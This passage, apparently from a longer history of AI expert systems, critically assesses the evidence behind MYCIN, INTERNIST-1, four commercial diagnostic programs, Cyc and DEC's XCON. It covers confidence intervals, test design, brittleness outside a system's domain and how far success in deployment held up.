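MYCIN's score on ten cases is an estimate of the share of all similar cases in which most evaluators would accept its treatment. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of shares that fit the observed result reasonably well. For a score of 7, the lower end is the share at which MYCIN would score seven or more out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the share at which it would score seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That interval runs from about 35% to 93%. For the faculty members who scored 5, the interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

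Ten cases are enough to rule out a very poor program. If most evaluators would accept MYCIN's treatment in only 30% of such cases, it would score seven or better about once in a hundred tries. But ten cases are much weaker evidence about rare failures. A program that missed a treatable organism in one case out of four would still miss none in ten cases about 6% of the time.

The 80 ratings look like a bigger sample. If they were 80 independent verdicts, the interval around MYCIN's 65% would run from about 54% to 75%. But eight people judging the same prescription for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by

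1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ratings per case and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same prescription. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the data in 1979 and found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. The evaluators accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, and two people accepting at random at that rate would agree about 50.2% of the time. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.18, so MYCIN's 80 ratings carry roughly as much information as

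80 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.18) ≈ 35

independent ones. That widens the interval to about 49% to 81%. This is only a rough figure, because it assumes that the correlation was the same for MYCIN as for everyone else.

Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers (F = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01). The degrees of freedom imply 80 data points, each one evaluator's total for one prescriber. The test therefore accounts for how the result might vary with a different panel of evaluators, but not with a different set of ten patients.

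A significant F test also doesn't show which prescribers differed. That can be calculated from the published totals and the F value using Tukey's test, the method the team chose for comparing individuals. Two prescribers had to be about 22 ratings apart for the difference to be significant. MYCIN beat the medical student by 28, but it beat the weakest faculty member by only 18 and the resident, a doctor in training, by 16. So the study shows a significant difference from the student, but not from the other two. It also can't show that MYCIN was equal to the specialists, since a test this small could easily miss a real difference.

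MYCIN's first place means even less. It led the best faculty member by only two ratings, and Letsinger found 37 ratings that contradicted others by the same evaluator. In 15, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in 22, an evaluator gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. The evaluators could see the doses, and some probably judged those too, despite instructions to judge only the choice of drug. Seven of the ten prescribers finished within eight ratings of each other. If those seven were equally good, MYCIN would finish first by luck about one time in seven. By the standard calculation for two separate samples, a study would need roughly 90 cases per prescriber to distinguish a program that wins majority approval in 70% of cases from a specialist who wins it in 50%.

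Letsinger's other results show how loose the standard was. The panel was too evenly divided to reach a two-thirds verdict either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions. Eight people tossing coins would have failed to reach two-thirds about 71 times in 100. He checked whether a few odd cases, differences in evaluators' leniency, or rival schools of thought explained the disagreement, but none accounted for much of it.

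He also scored the evaluators against each other, wherever one had chosen the same treatment as a prescriber. Four of the eight did better than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own. Still, these results don't support the claim that MYCIN was better than leading specialists, which is different from the claim that it was better than the Stanford faculty.

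### What the study left out

The ten cases were deliberately hard. Yu and colleagues argued that a run of ordinary admissions would have covered too few kinds of meningitis to test either the program or the doctors properly. That is a good reason to use hard cases in a first test. But a hospital deciding whether to use MYCIN would want to know how it performed on ordinary admissions, where Yu and colleagues expected specialists to agree more and where a doctor might not need the program at all. The deliberate selection was soon forgotten, even within the team. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book, describes the cases as "randomly selected".

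All ten patients also had infectious meningitis, so the study could not show what the program would do with a patient whose symptoms had another cause. A doctor has to decide whether the cause is meningitis before consulting a program about it.

MYCIN also worked from summaries in which somebody had already collected the relevant findings, not from data entered by doctors on a ward. A busy or careless user could have given it much worse information, and it did not always detect errors. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and it accepted the answer. Finally, the patients had been treated long before, so the study could not show whether anyone would have recovered faster or suffered fewer side effects on MYCIN's advice, or whether a doctor would have followed it.

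Yu and colleagues were open about most of this. They called the small number of cases their main limitation, explaining that each evaluator already had to assess ten complex cases and 100 prescriptions. They asked for further studies in clinics and listed acceptability to doctors, effects on patients, cost and legal questions as unresolved. Two of their statements go further than the data. They wrote that the results "demonstrate the program's reliability", but ten cases are too few to show that. They also wrote that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence, but gave no scores for those cases.

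The clinical studies never took place. The team had stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978, the year before the paper appeared. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons, hardly any of which concern the quality of the advice. A consultation involved 50 or 60 questions, and few doctors wanted to type the answers when they could phone a specialist. Much of the information was already on other computers in the same building, but connecting them was not worth the trouble for a research program. MYCIN ran on computers found in computer science laboratories but not in hospitals, and it covered only a narrow group of infections.

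The project also had problems with money and people. Medical agencies wanted a finished product, other agencies would pay only for the computer science, and by 1977 the team's medical collaborators were moving on. Doctors at a teaching hospital like Stanford's may not have needed help with antibiotics, or at least did not want it. The team had assumed that a program that performed well on an important problem would spread by itself, and later called this naive. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) confirms that MYCIN never entered routine use.

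### INTERNIST-1 and the published cases

MYCIN covered two kinds of infection. INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers and Harry Pople began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Myers had chaired the medical school's department of medicine and was a famous diagnostician.

The program stored its knowledge as profiles of more than 500 diseases, whereas MYCIN had used rules. Each profile listed the findings that occur in a disease and rated each one on how strongly it suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. The program converted these ratings into points. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice added 4 points and a certain abnormality in a liver biopsy added 20, while a normal result on a test that is almost always abnormal in this disease subtracted 30. An important finding that the disease couldn't explain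 subtracted up to 40. The program settled on a diagnosis when it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. It then set aside the findings that diagnosis explained and started again on the rest.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. At each conference an invited doctor, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case before the pathologist reveals the answer. This standard was firmer than MYCIN's because a biopsy or autopsy does not depend on which specialists are on the panel. Miller (2002) argued in an editorial that evaluators of medical programs should first look for an objective standard of this kind.

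The team used cases from 1969, a year they had not drawn on while developing the program. They entered only the findings that the discussant had and did not change the knowledge base during the test. The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses for the program to find.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
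| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the hospital's clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. With 43 diagnoses, the 95% interval around the program's score runs from about 42% to 73%, and it would be wider if it accounted for some patients having several diagnoses. The program could have been as good as the clinicians or much worse, but it was probably not as good as the discussants.

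These figures apply only to diseases in the program's knowledge base. Miller and colleagues went through 42 cases and rejected 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from it. They reported this openly and considered it fair, since the program cannot diagnose a disease it has no profile for. It was a fair test of the reasoning method, but a doctor with a puzzling patient has no way of knowing whether the program covers the disease. Miller and colleagues estimated that it covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If it identified 58% of those and none of the others, its score on an unfiltered set of cases would be a little over 40%.

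The program could not reason about anatomy, so in one case it could not tell whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour when the patient had pancreatitis. Miller (2010) explains in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the program also could not properly describe the order in which symptoms developed, which helps a doctor tell appendicitis from a chronic bowel disease.

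Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Pople started a successor with a richer model of disease. But Myers had already put about ten years of work into the knowledge base, and he said he did not have another "person-century" left to fill the new one. He and Miller kept the old profiles and built a microcomputer program around them called Quick Medical Reference, or QMR.

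### Four commercial programs

By the early 1990s doctors could buy QMR and several rivals. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), by Eta Berner and colleagues, compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. The testers entered each case into each program, using the vocabulary its developer provided, and the program produced a ranked list of diagnoses.

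The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. With 105 cases, each figure is accurate to within about ten percentage points, compared with about thirty for MYCIN's 7 out of 10. But on average the experts considered only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions relevant, and no program suggested even half of the diagnoses on the experts' own list. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* adds that the correct diagnosis was among the top five or ten suggestions only about 35% to 45% of the time, so a vendor could accurately quote either 71% or 35% from the same study.

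The programs' one clear strength was suggesting diagnoses that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant, about two per case on average. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended them for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. A program that helps such physicians is useful, but it does not supply expertise to people who lack it. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), the journal's editorial on the study, gave the programs a C.

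*Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) analyzed the 105 cases further. It found that a program's success on a case was significantly related to whether its knowledge base contained the disease, the factor Miller and colleagues had removed from their test. Longer lists of diagnoses were no more likely to include the right answer.

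Results also varied with the cases and the testers. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a later review, pooled the published tests and put Iliad's accuracy at 62%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 86%. The interval is wide because the tests disagreed so much, and a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret when it depends this much on who ran the test. Researchers still use the journal's cases. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran 201 of them through ChatGPT-4 and a current diagnostic program.

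Testing a program alone also doesn't show whether it improves a doctor's decisions. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, 1999), physicians worked through cases with a diagnostic program. They did better on the cases the program had handled well in earlier testing, apparently because it reminded them of the right diagnosis.

Evidence from practice was less encouraging. Wyatt cites a review of randomised trials in which only one of five diagnostic programs produced an improvement, compared with 33 of 45 programs that advised on treatment or prevention. Five trials are very few, so the first figure warrants the same caution as MYCIN's ten cases. Still, Wyatt offers a plausible explanation, which is that doctors more often need help choosing a treatment than naming the disease. One expert system for chest pain hardly helped in an emergency room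 because the delays came mainly from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit rather than from medical decisions.

Wyatt also describes a success with a simpler kind of program. A system from Leeds for acute abdominal pain used 55 indicators and ordinary probability calculations of the kind that MYCIN's builders had considered unworkable. In 12 hospitals it halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary operations. No test of MYCIN or INTERNIST-1 measured comparable outcomes.

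### The claim the tests support

MYCIN chose drugs for ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from one county hospital, using written summaries. Outside specialists accepted its choices about as often as those of Stanford specialists, and more often than those of a medical student. In 19 published cases that involved only diseases in its knowledge base, INTERNIST-1 found somewhat fewer diagnoses than the treating hospital's clinicians and clearly fewer than the discussants. The four commercial programs listed the right diagnosis for between half and three-quarters of 105 hard cases, usually along with many irrelevant diagnoses.

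## Brittleness: failure outside the intended domain

The tests of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 used only patients whose diseases the programs covered. In daily use, programs also receive cases their builders never planned for, and during the 1980s many researchers came to believe that expert systems handled these badly. They called this weakness brittleness. A brittle system loses accuracy sharply just outside its intended domain and gives no sign that a case falls outside that domain.

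Brittleness matters for any claim that a program performs like an expert. A good doctor who sees an unfamiliar disease will usually notice that it is unfamiliar and call a colleague. A buyer who hears "expert-level" will expect the program to recognize unfamiliar cases in a similar way, but tests on familiar cases provide no evidence that it can.

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the word a little more broadly, calling expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original plans and "usually don't recognize their own limitations". The second fault can hurt a patient, while the first costs the program's owner money. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists brittleness separately from lack of common sense and inability to learn. This separation is sensible because researchers have proposed each of the other two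 as the cause of brittleness, and its cause should not be built into its definition.

### Brittle, narrow or simply wrong

Suppose four companies each sell a program that diagnoses faults in petrol engines. A tester gives every program 100 faults in petrol engines and then 100 in diesel engines, which have many of the same parts but no spark plugs. The programs state how confident they are in each answer. The results, which are made up, look like this:

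| Program | Petrol: correct | Petrol: average confidence | Diesel: correct | Diesel: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 90 | 90% | 35 | 88% |
| Narrow | 90 | 90% | Declines all 100 | None |
| Inaccurate | 60 | 90% | 55 | 90% |
| Gradually worse | 90 | 90% | 65 | 65% |

The brittle program's accuracy falls by 55 points on diesel engines, but its confidence falls by only two. The narrow program is useless for diesels, but it misleads no one because the mechanic knows to look elsewhere. The inaccurate program is overconfident about every engine, which a test on petrol engines would reveal. That test could not distinguish the other three programs, because they all score 90 on it.

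Ordinary use might not expose the brittle program either. In a garage where one engine in ten is a diesel, it would be right

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 35% = 84.5%

of the time, which a mechanic could easily put down to a few hard cases. Yet the diesels would account for 6.5 of every 15.5 wrong answers.

Bad input is a separate problem. McCarthy's male patient with amniotic fluid was an impossible case rather than an unusual one. A program that accepts it has poor error checking but might still do well with every real patient.

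MYCIN was sometimes narrow without being brittle. The team finished the program before scientists understood Legionnaires' disease and the bacteria that cause it. McCarthy reports that MYCIN was "very stubborn" about new bacteria and replied "unrecognized response". That would annoy a doctor, but it would at least show that the program could not help.

Miller and colleagues could have measured brittleness with the 23 cases they left out because INTERNIST-1's knowledge base did not fully cover them. Running those cases would have shown how often the program remained undecided and how often it settled on a wrong disease. Berner, Jackson and Algina later found that commercial diagnostic programs did better on diseases in their knowledge bases, but this does not show whether the programs gave any warning about the others. The works that made brittleness a familiar idea mostly relied on weaker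 evidence.

### How researchers came to see it

The problem showed up when William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, tried to use the program's rules for teaching. He built a tutoring program, GUIDON, assuming that rules good enough to advise doctors would also be good enough to instruct students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reports that the results were a surprise. MYCIN could show which rule it was using and which question the rule would help to answer, but not explain why the rule was true.

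One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. It omitted the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The knowledge base also lacked the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules the physicians believed and followed, they very often could not.

The rules also mixed different kinds of conditions without labelling them. One rule concluded that certain bacteria might be the cause if the patient had meningitis, the evidence was only circumstantial, the meningitis was bacterial, the patient was over 17 and the patient was an alcoholic. The first three conditions mainly controlled the order in which the program worked. The rule's author added the age condition on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. Only the last condition was medical evidence. The rule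 would not apply to a sixteen-year-old who drank heavily, and the user could not tell from the rule that the age limit was there for convenience rather than for a medical reason.

Clancey argued that the missing reasons limited MYCIN's advice in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that children should not have tetracycline because it blackens their teeth also knows to break the rule when a child might otherwise die of an infection. Clancey also described an outbreak of meningitis from coccidioides, a fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley. Doctors expected it in people who had been to the valley, but several years earlier it had appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, and newspapers reported that freak winds had carried it there. According to Clancey, MYCIN's rules could not diagnose these cases, but a doctor could understand them because the fungus still caused disease in the usual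 way and only its route to the patient had changed.

Clancey identified what the rules left out by reading them closely, but he reported no trial of MYCIN on patients from the outbreak. He therefore gave strong evidence of what the rules lacked but only weak evidence of how often it mattered. The people who wrote the rules believed that the program performed well without the missing knowledge.

McCarthy illustrated this brittleness with an anecdote about MYCIN. If a user told the program that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death, so it could not account for the possibility that a patient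 might die before a treatment worked.

MYCIN's job was to choose antibiotics, and its choice in this example was reasonable. Its mistake was to present a small part of the treatment as the whole, but McCarthy accepted that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea too. He asked specialists whether someone could sell MYCIN to doctors on cassettes. Some said yes, if there were a way to keep it up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits, though McCarthy suspected that they underestimated doctors.

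*Expert Systems Without Computers* (Doyle, 1984) argued that expert systems could also fail inside their intended domain. A system might work perfectly on one case and "fail horribly" on another that differed only slightly, and often only the knowledge engineer would foresee the failure. Success on a few dozen test cases was therefore little reason to trust the system on others. Doyle gave no failure rates, so this too was an argument rather than a measurement. But if small changes can cause failures, testers may not be able to rely on the manual's description of where the system works.

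Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explained why builders overlook such failures. They imagined an expert typing in a rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. The rule seems sensible because people know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has none of that knowledge, so the rule might as well be that if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then F002(B,C) is true. The paper calls this a "knowledge illusion". The program will do well until a patient misunderstands the question, or lies about drug use or a family history of insanity.

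In his 1986 essay "Escaping Brittleness", John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, argued that rule-based programs break down in new situations because their designers have to anticipate everything. He proposed a program that changes its own rules. The essay did not measure how expert systems failed.

The best-known example appeared a year later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) imagined giving a program for diagnosing skin diseases the details of an old car with reddish spots, and wrote that the program "might decide" that the car had measles. This thought experiment is memorable but rather misleading about the danger, because nobody would treat a car for measles. A wrong diagnosis for a patient with an unusual rash would be far more dangerous, because it would look correct.

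Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that expert systems operate on a high plateau of competence and then fall off it "precipitously". People fall off too, they wrote, but their plateau is much broader and the fall is gentler. This was a significant admission from Feigenbaum, who held that a few hundred rules could match a professional. In the paper, they made that claim more carefully, writing that on many useful tasks that are narrow enough, 50 to 1,000 rules will bring a program to the level of a typical practitioner. A buyer would have wanted to know about both the limit on the task and the lower standard of comparison.

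### Why a rule gives no warning

Clancey's analysis suggests an explanation of brittleness, which can be set out in steps:

1. An expert's rule works for a reason, such as the effect of tetracycline on growing teeth.
2. The reason is the same in nearly every ordinary case, so the expert and the knowledge engineer leave it out.
3. The rule stops being good advice when the reason no longer holds, or when something more important outweighs it.
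4. The inference engine checks only whether the written conditions are true.
5. When those conditions are true but the rule is no longer good advice, the engine therefore applies it with its usual certainty and gives no warning.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik described the same gap in *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (1986). They noted that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them, and that the knowledge in such programs often comes without any statement of its limits.

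But the explanation doesn't show that a program needs to contain the reasons. Builders can write an exception directly into a rule, as MYCIN's builders sometimes did. In one rule, a rash of tiny red spots suggested one kind of bacterial meningitis unless the patient had leukaemia, which can cause the same rash. Somebody has to think of the exception first, though. Lenat and Feigenbaum described experts correcting a program as it made mistakes, but this method will mainly produce exceptions for mistakes somebody has already noticed.

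A program doesn't always give bad advice outside its domain. MYCIN stopped at once when given a new bacterium, because it had no entry for that organism. It accepted the cholera case because it recognised both the organism and the site. A rule-based program is probably most dangerous when its limited vocabulary makes an unusual case look ordinary.

The physicians often could not give reasons for the rules either, which is a harder problem for the explanation. If missing reasons are enough to make a program brittle, we might expect these physicians to be brittle too. Clancey thought that doctors rarely reason from causes in ordinary cases but do so when they no longer understand a problem. That may be right, but a physician who cannot explain a rule when asked will not always be able to work out its reason in an emergency. Something else may protect the patient, and researchers disagreed about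 what it was.

### Skill, learning or common knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, argued that rules cannot fully capture skill. In his view, beginners follow rules, but experts have seen so many cases that they recognise what to do without them. When a knowledge engineer asks an expert for rules, the expert will go back to the ones he learned as a beginner. The program then gets those rules without the experience the expert uses to judge when to ignore them.

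Feigenbaum was more hopeful in a 1977 passage that Doyle quotes. He agreed that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but thought that a second person could uncover this knowledge by patiently working through many specific problems. Doyle offers some support for this from a 1980 workshop, where two experts had written down their expertise without help and teams of knowledge engineers turned their notes into working prototypes in a couple of days. However, the workshop involved only two experts, and the prototypes were far from matching an expert's ability.

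MYCIN's results are better evidence against Dreyfus. Outside specialists accepted its prescriptions about as often as those of Stanford's own specialists, so rules can sometimes do a narrow job about as well as specialists. But MYCIN worked from summaries someone else had prepared, and one evaluator had complained that it could not sense how sick a patient was, which is the sort of judgement Dreyfus had in mind. His objection is too strong if it means that rules can never match an expert at anything. It is more convincing as an account of how experts notice that a case is odd before they can say why.

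Holland blamed brittleness on the inability to learn. In his design, many rules are active at once and compete to act, and each has a strength that depends on its past success. When a rule's action leads to a reward, the program passes credit back through the earlier rules that led to it. It also combines parts of strong rules into new rules, which replace weak ones. The designer doesn't have to foresee every situation, because rules that stop working lose strength and others take over.

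This would have fixed a defect in programs like MYCIN. McCarthy observed that MYCIN never compared one patient's infection with another's, so it would have been difficult to make it learn from experience. But a program like Holland's discovers a bad rule only after the rule has failed. That is acceptable in a game, which the program can lose a thousand times, but much less useful for the first patient with an unfamiliar disease. Learning also needs feedback, and MYCIN's team had already found that a patient's recovery is a poor guide to whether the treatment was right.

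Douglas Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they knew too little about the world. In his example, an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on a comparison with leaking water pipes, and finally on hitting it. An expert system has only its specialised rules. The Cyc team still considered brittleness "mainly due to a lack of common sense" in a later paper, *Common Sense Reasoning*.

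This explanation fits some of the examples better than others. Anyone who knows that cars do not catch diseases can reject the measles diagnosis. Spotting the cholera error takes the common sense to see that a cure is useless if the patient dies first, but also the medical knowledge that cholera can kill in less than two weeks. In the tetracycline case, weighing teeth against life is common sense, but knowing that the rule was about teeth takes medical knowledge. Most adults would be dangerous doctors, so a program with all the common knowledge of an ordinary adult could still give dangerous medical advice outside its specialty.

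Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they called their idea the Breadth Hypothesis, rather than a principle, because they had less hard evidence for it than for the value of specialised knowledge. The evidence they presented came mainly from programs for understanding language and for learning, not from tests of expert systems outside their domains.

Lenat also had an answer to Holland. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he argued that the lack of a large base of common knowledge was the main obstacle to machine learning itself. On this view, a program has to know a great deal before it can learn much, so people would have to enter the first large part of that knowledge by hand.

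### Cyc

Lenat set out to do this at MCC, the American research consortium, with a project named Cyc, from "encyclopedia". He planned to encode the facts in encyclopedia articles and, more importantly, the knowledge that their writers assumed every reader already had.

Cyc's knowledge was supposed to reduce brittleness by showing where rules could fail. In the example of the doctor's question, the person entering the rule would specify that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc would then find that querying requires people to understand each other, want to communicate, and remember accurately. By reversing each requirement, it could produce exceptions without the expert having to think of them: the patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to tell the truth, or may remember wrongly.

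Entering the knowledge was laborious even for simple sentences. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in the statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The wings might be small compared with a metre stick, for example, or with the bird's other parts. The article meant that grebes' wings are small for their bodies by the standards of water birds. The team gave each meaning its own representation. To explain how Wellington could be saddened by Napoleon's death on St Helena, they had to record that news of famous people travels, that enemies take an interest in each other, and eventually why people pass on news.

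In their 1985 plan, Lenat and colleagues were unusually open about how to judge its progress. Each new article then required dozens of new pieces of common-sense knowledge, and they guessed that the rate would settle at about one piece for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If the rate did not fall, they wrote, that would be a finding about common sense. If they could not represent an example of each of about 400 types of article within a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project. Forecasts with stated conditions for failure were much better than most of what vendors were telling their customers. Lenat (1995) wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success".

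Published estimates of the labor required differ more than tenfold. The 1985 plan estimated about 150 person-years to enter a one-volume encyclopedia of some 30,000 mostly one-paragraph articles, at a paragraph per person per day. *Communications of the ACM* puts Lenat's estimate at about 2,000 person-years. The two may refer to different encyclopedias. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so at the same rate it would have taken about 6,750 person-years.

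The reports of what MCC spent are harder to accept. According to Communications of the ACM, the consortium gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million, starting in 1983. Lenat gave the starting date as 1984 and wrote of "dozens" of people entering knowledge. Four hundred researchers working until the project left MCC in 1994 would have put in about 4,000 person-years, twice the larger estimate. The figures of 400 researchers and $500 million probably describe MCC as a whole, which had other large projects. They may well belong together, since they come to $125,000 per person-year, a plausible cost for a research laboratory. At that rate, 50 people working on Cyc for ten years would have cost about $60 million. This is a rough guess, but it fits Lenat's description much better.

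Lenat had expected that from the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to gather most further knowledge by reading and learning. Communications of the ACM reports that this vision "did not materialize", partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to build. A private company took over Cyc in 1994 and continued to develop and license it. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules. That number measures how much the project entered or generated, but not whether any expert system became less brittle by using it.

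The 1985 plan included the right test of Lenat's diagnosis, which was to connect Cyc to existing expert systems and measure how much they improved. But under the plan, a lack of improvement might only mean that Cyc was not big enough yet, so a failed test could not have counted for much against the diagnosis until the project was nearly complete.

Cyc's disappointing results are therefore better evidence against entering common knowledge by hand than against the idea that programs need it. Large language models have since acquired a lot of this knowledge by training on text, which counts against Lenat's view that people had to enter a large base by hand before machines could learn much. Senator describes the models' knowledge as extensive and easy to access, though nobody has checked it and some of it may be wrong. But broad knowledge and learning have not eliminated brittleness, since some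 language models that answer a familiar question correctly still fail when a tester changes its details.

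## Success in use: XCON, other fielded systems and the market's collapse

Sellers could answer worries about brittleness by pointing to programs that companies relied on every day, such as the expert system DEC used for its computer orders. But people used "successful system" to mean four different things, and evidence for one was not evidence for the next. It could mean a prototype that gave good answers on the cases its builders showed it, a deployed system that did real work for people who had not built it, a system still in use years later after the products had changed and the original team had left, or a system worth its full cost, including upkeep.

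Even *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, a fairly cautious 1986 article by Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, used the phrase "successful projects" for three systems at different stages of use. XCON had been doing DEC's work for six years. The first version of the Dipmeter Advisor was so slow that Schlumberger had to rewrite it. Pride, which helped Xerox engineers design the path that paper takes through a copier, had found flaws in a real design and proposed a better one, but it was not yet in regular use.

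### How DEC came to rely on XCON

DEC let its customers choose the parts of their computers almost freely, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where every board, cable and cabinet would go. DEC had tried and failed three times to automate this job with ordinary software. In 1978 Sam Fuller, who had just moved to DEC from Carnegie Mellon, suggested trying a rule-based program instead, and John McDermott offered to build a prototype. The program was called R1 at first and later XCON.

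McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) is an unusually frank history of the project. XCON worked forward from the customer's order. Under one of its rules, roughly, if the program was placing circuit boards, the next board was a certain terminal interface, and there were enough free slots for it, the program checked whether there was panel space for it too. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with three possible next steps at each. The program could nearly always determine the right one from what it had already placed, so it rarely had to undo anything.

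This was partly luck. McDermott and DEC started with the new VAX-11/780, which had about 420 components. They had nearly chosen an older line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if they had started with the PDP-11, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

In April 1979 McDermott showed a version with about 250 rules to some 60 people at DEC. It could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. His suggestion that an adequate version might take four or five months "somehow became a commitment" to get at least 75% of orders right by the end of September. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. By then the program had about 750 rules, so the April version had held at most a third of the knowledge it needed.

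DEC then tested whether XCON could replace its human experts. Six of them checked its work on the 50 most recent orders, in batches of ten, and found 12 mistakes. After each batch, the team corrected the program and reran the failed orders. If each mistake affected a different order, XCON got 38 of the 50 right at the first attempt, or 76%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 87%. But ten of the mistakes concerned finer detail than the human configurers worked out. Not counting those, XCON got at least 48 of the 50 right, or 96%. The experts were very impressed, and DEC decided to start using the program in January 1980. People at DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

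McDermott (1980) wrote in *R1*, a short conference paper, that XCON had "true expertise" and that its configurations were "consistently adequate". By June 1980 XCON had processed more than 500 real orders, but the paper gives an error count only for the 50 test orders.

From May to the end of 1980, staff at DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders XCON processed. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a data-entry mistake, and a misunderstanding by the person complaining. If each group made up a fifth, the rules or component descriptions were at fault in about 24% of orders. On that assumption, XCON got roughly three-quarters of orders right, which is much closer to the strict reading of the test than to the generous one. "Consistently adequate" was an overclaim, but a mild one, because the paper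 also reported the 12 mistakes. McDermott corrected it himself a year later, when he wrote that after the test XCON had still been "a very inexperienced configurer" that had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

The factories also found a problem that no test of accuracy would have shown. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, as its designers had intended. But a factory with an incomplete order built what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a plan that included parts nobody had ordered was no use for assembly. McDermott was shocked when a factory manager mentioned this in July 1980, half a year after DEC began using the program. His team changed XCON to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

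DEC nearly cancelled the project three times, according to Bobrow and colleagues, because people had taken the word "expert" literally and the program kept making mistakes. It survived because a few managers believed in it and because DEC treated the mistakes as routine. DEC assigned each type of problem to a particular person to fix, and a supervisor checked the configurations before the technicians used them.

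### The rule counts and the cost

Published counts of XCON's rules vary widely. The highest is in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), a paper on DEC's plan to rewrite the program in a new rule language.

| Date | Rules | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | McDermott, 1981 | The first demonstration |
| June 1980 | 772 | McDermott, 1980 | The original version, including 480 rules specifically about configuration |
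| June 1980 | About 500 | McDermott, 1981 | A rewritten version |
| December 1980 | About 850 | McDermott, 1981 | The rewritten version with corrections and new functions |
| 1986 | About 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues | A version that also handled the PDP-11 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues | The version DEC planned to replace |

The figure of 480 rules, often given as the size of the first release, leaves out the general rules the program needed to use the others. The two figures for June 1980 differ because McDermott's team had rewritten the program that spring. They removed about 100 rules that only checked whether a step was finished, 50 that looked up component data, and 150 that duplicated others, and added about 50 new ones. This cut the total from 750 to 500 without making the program less capable.

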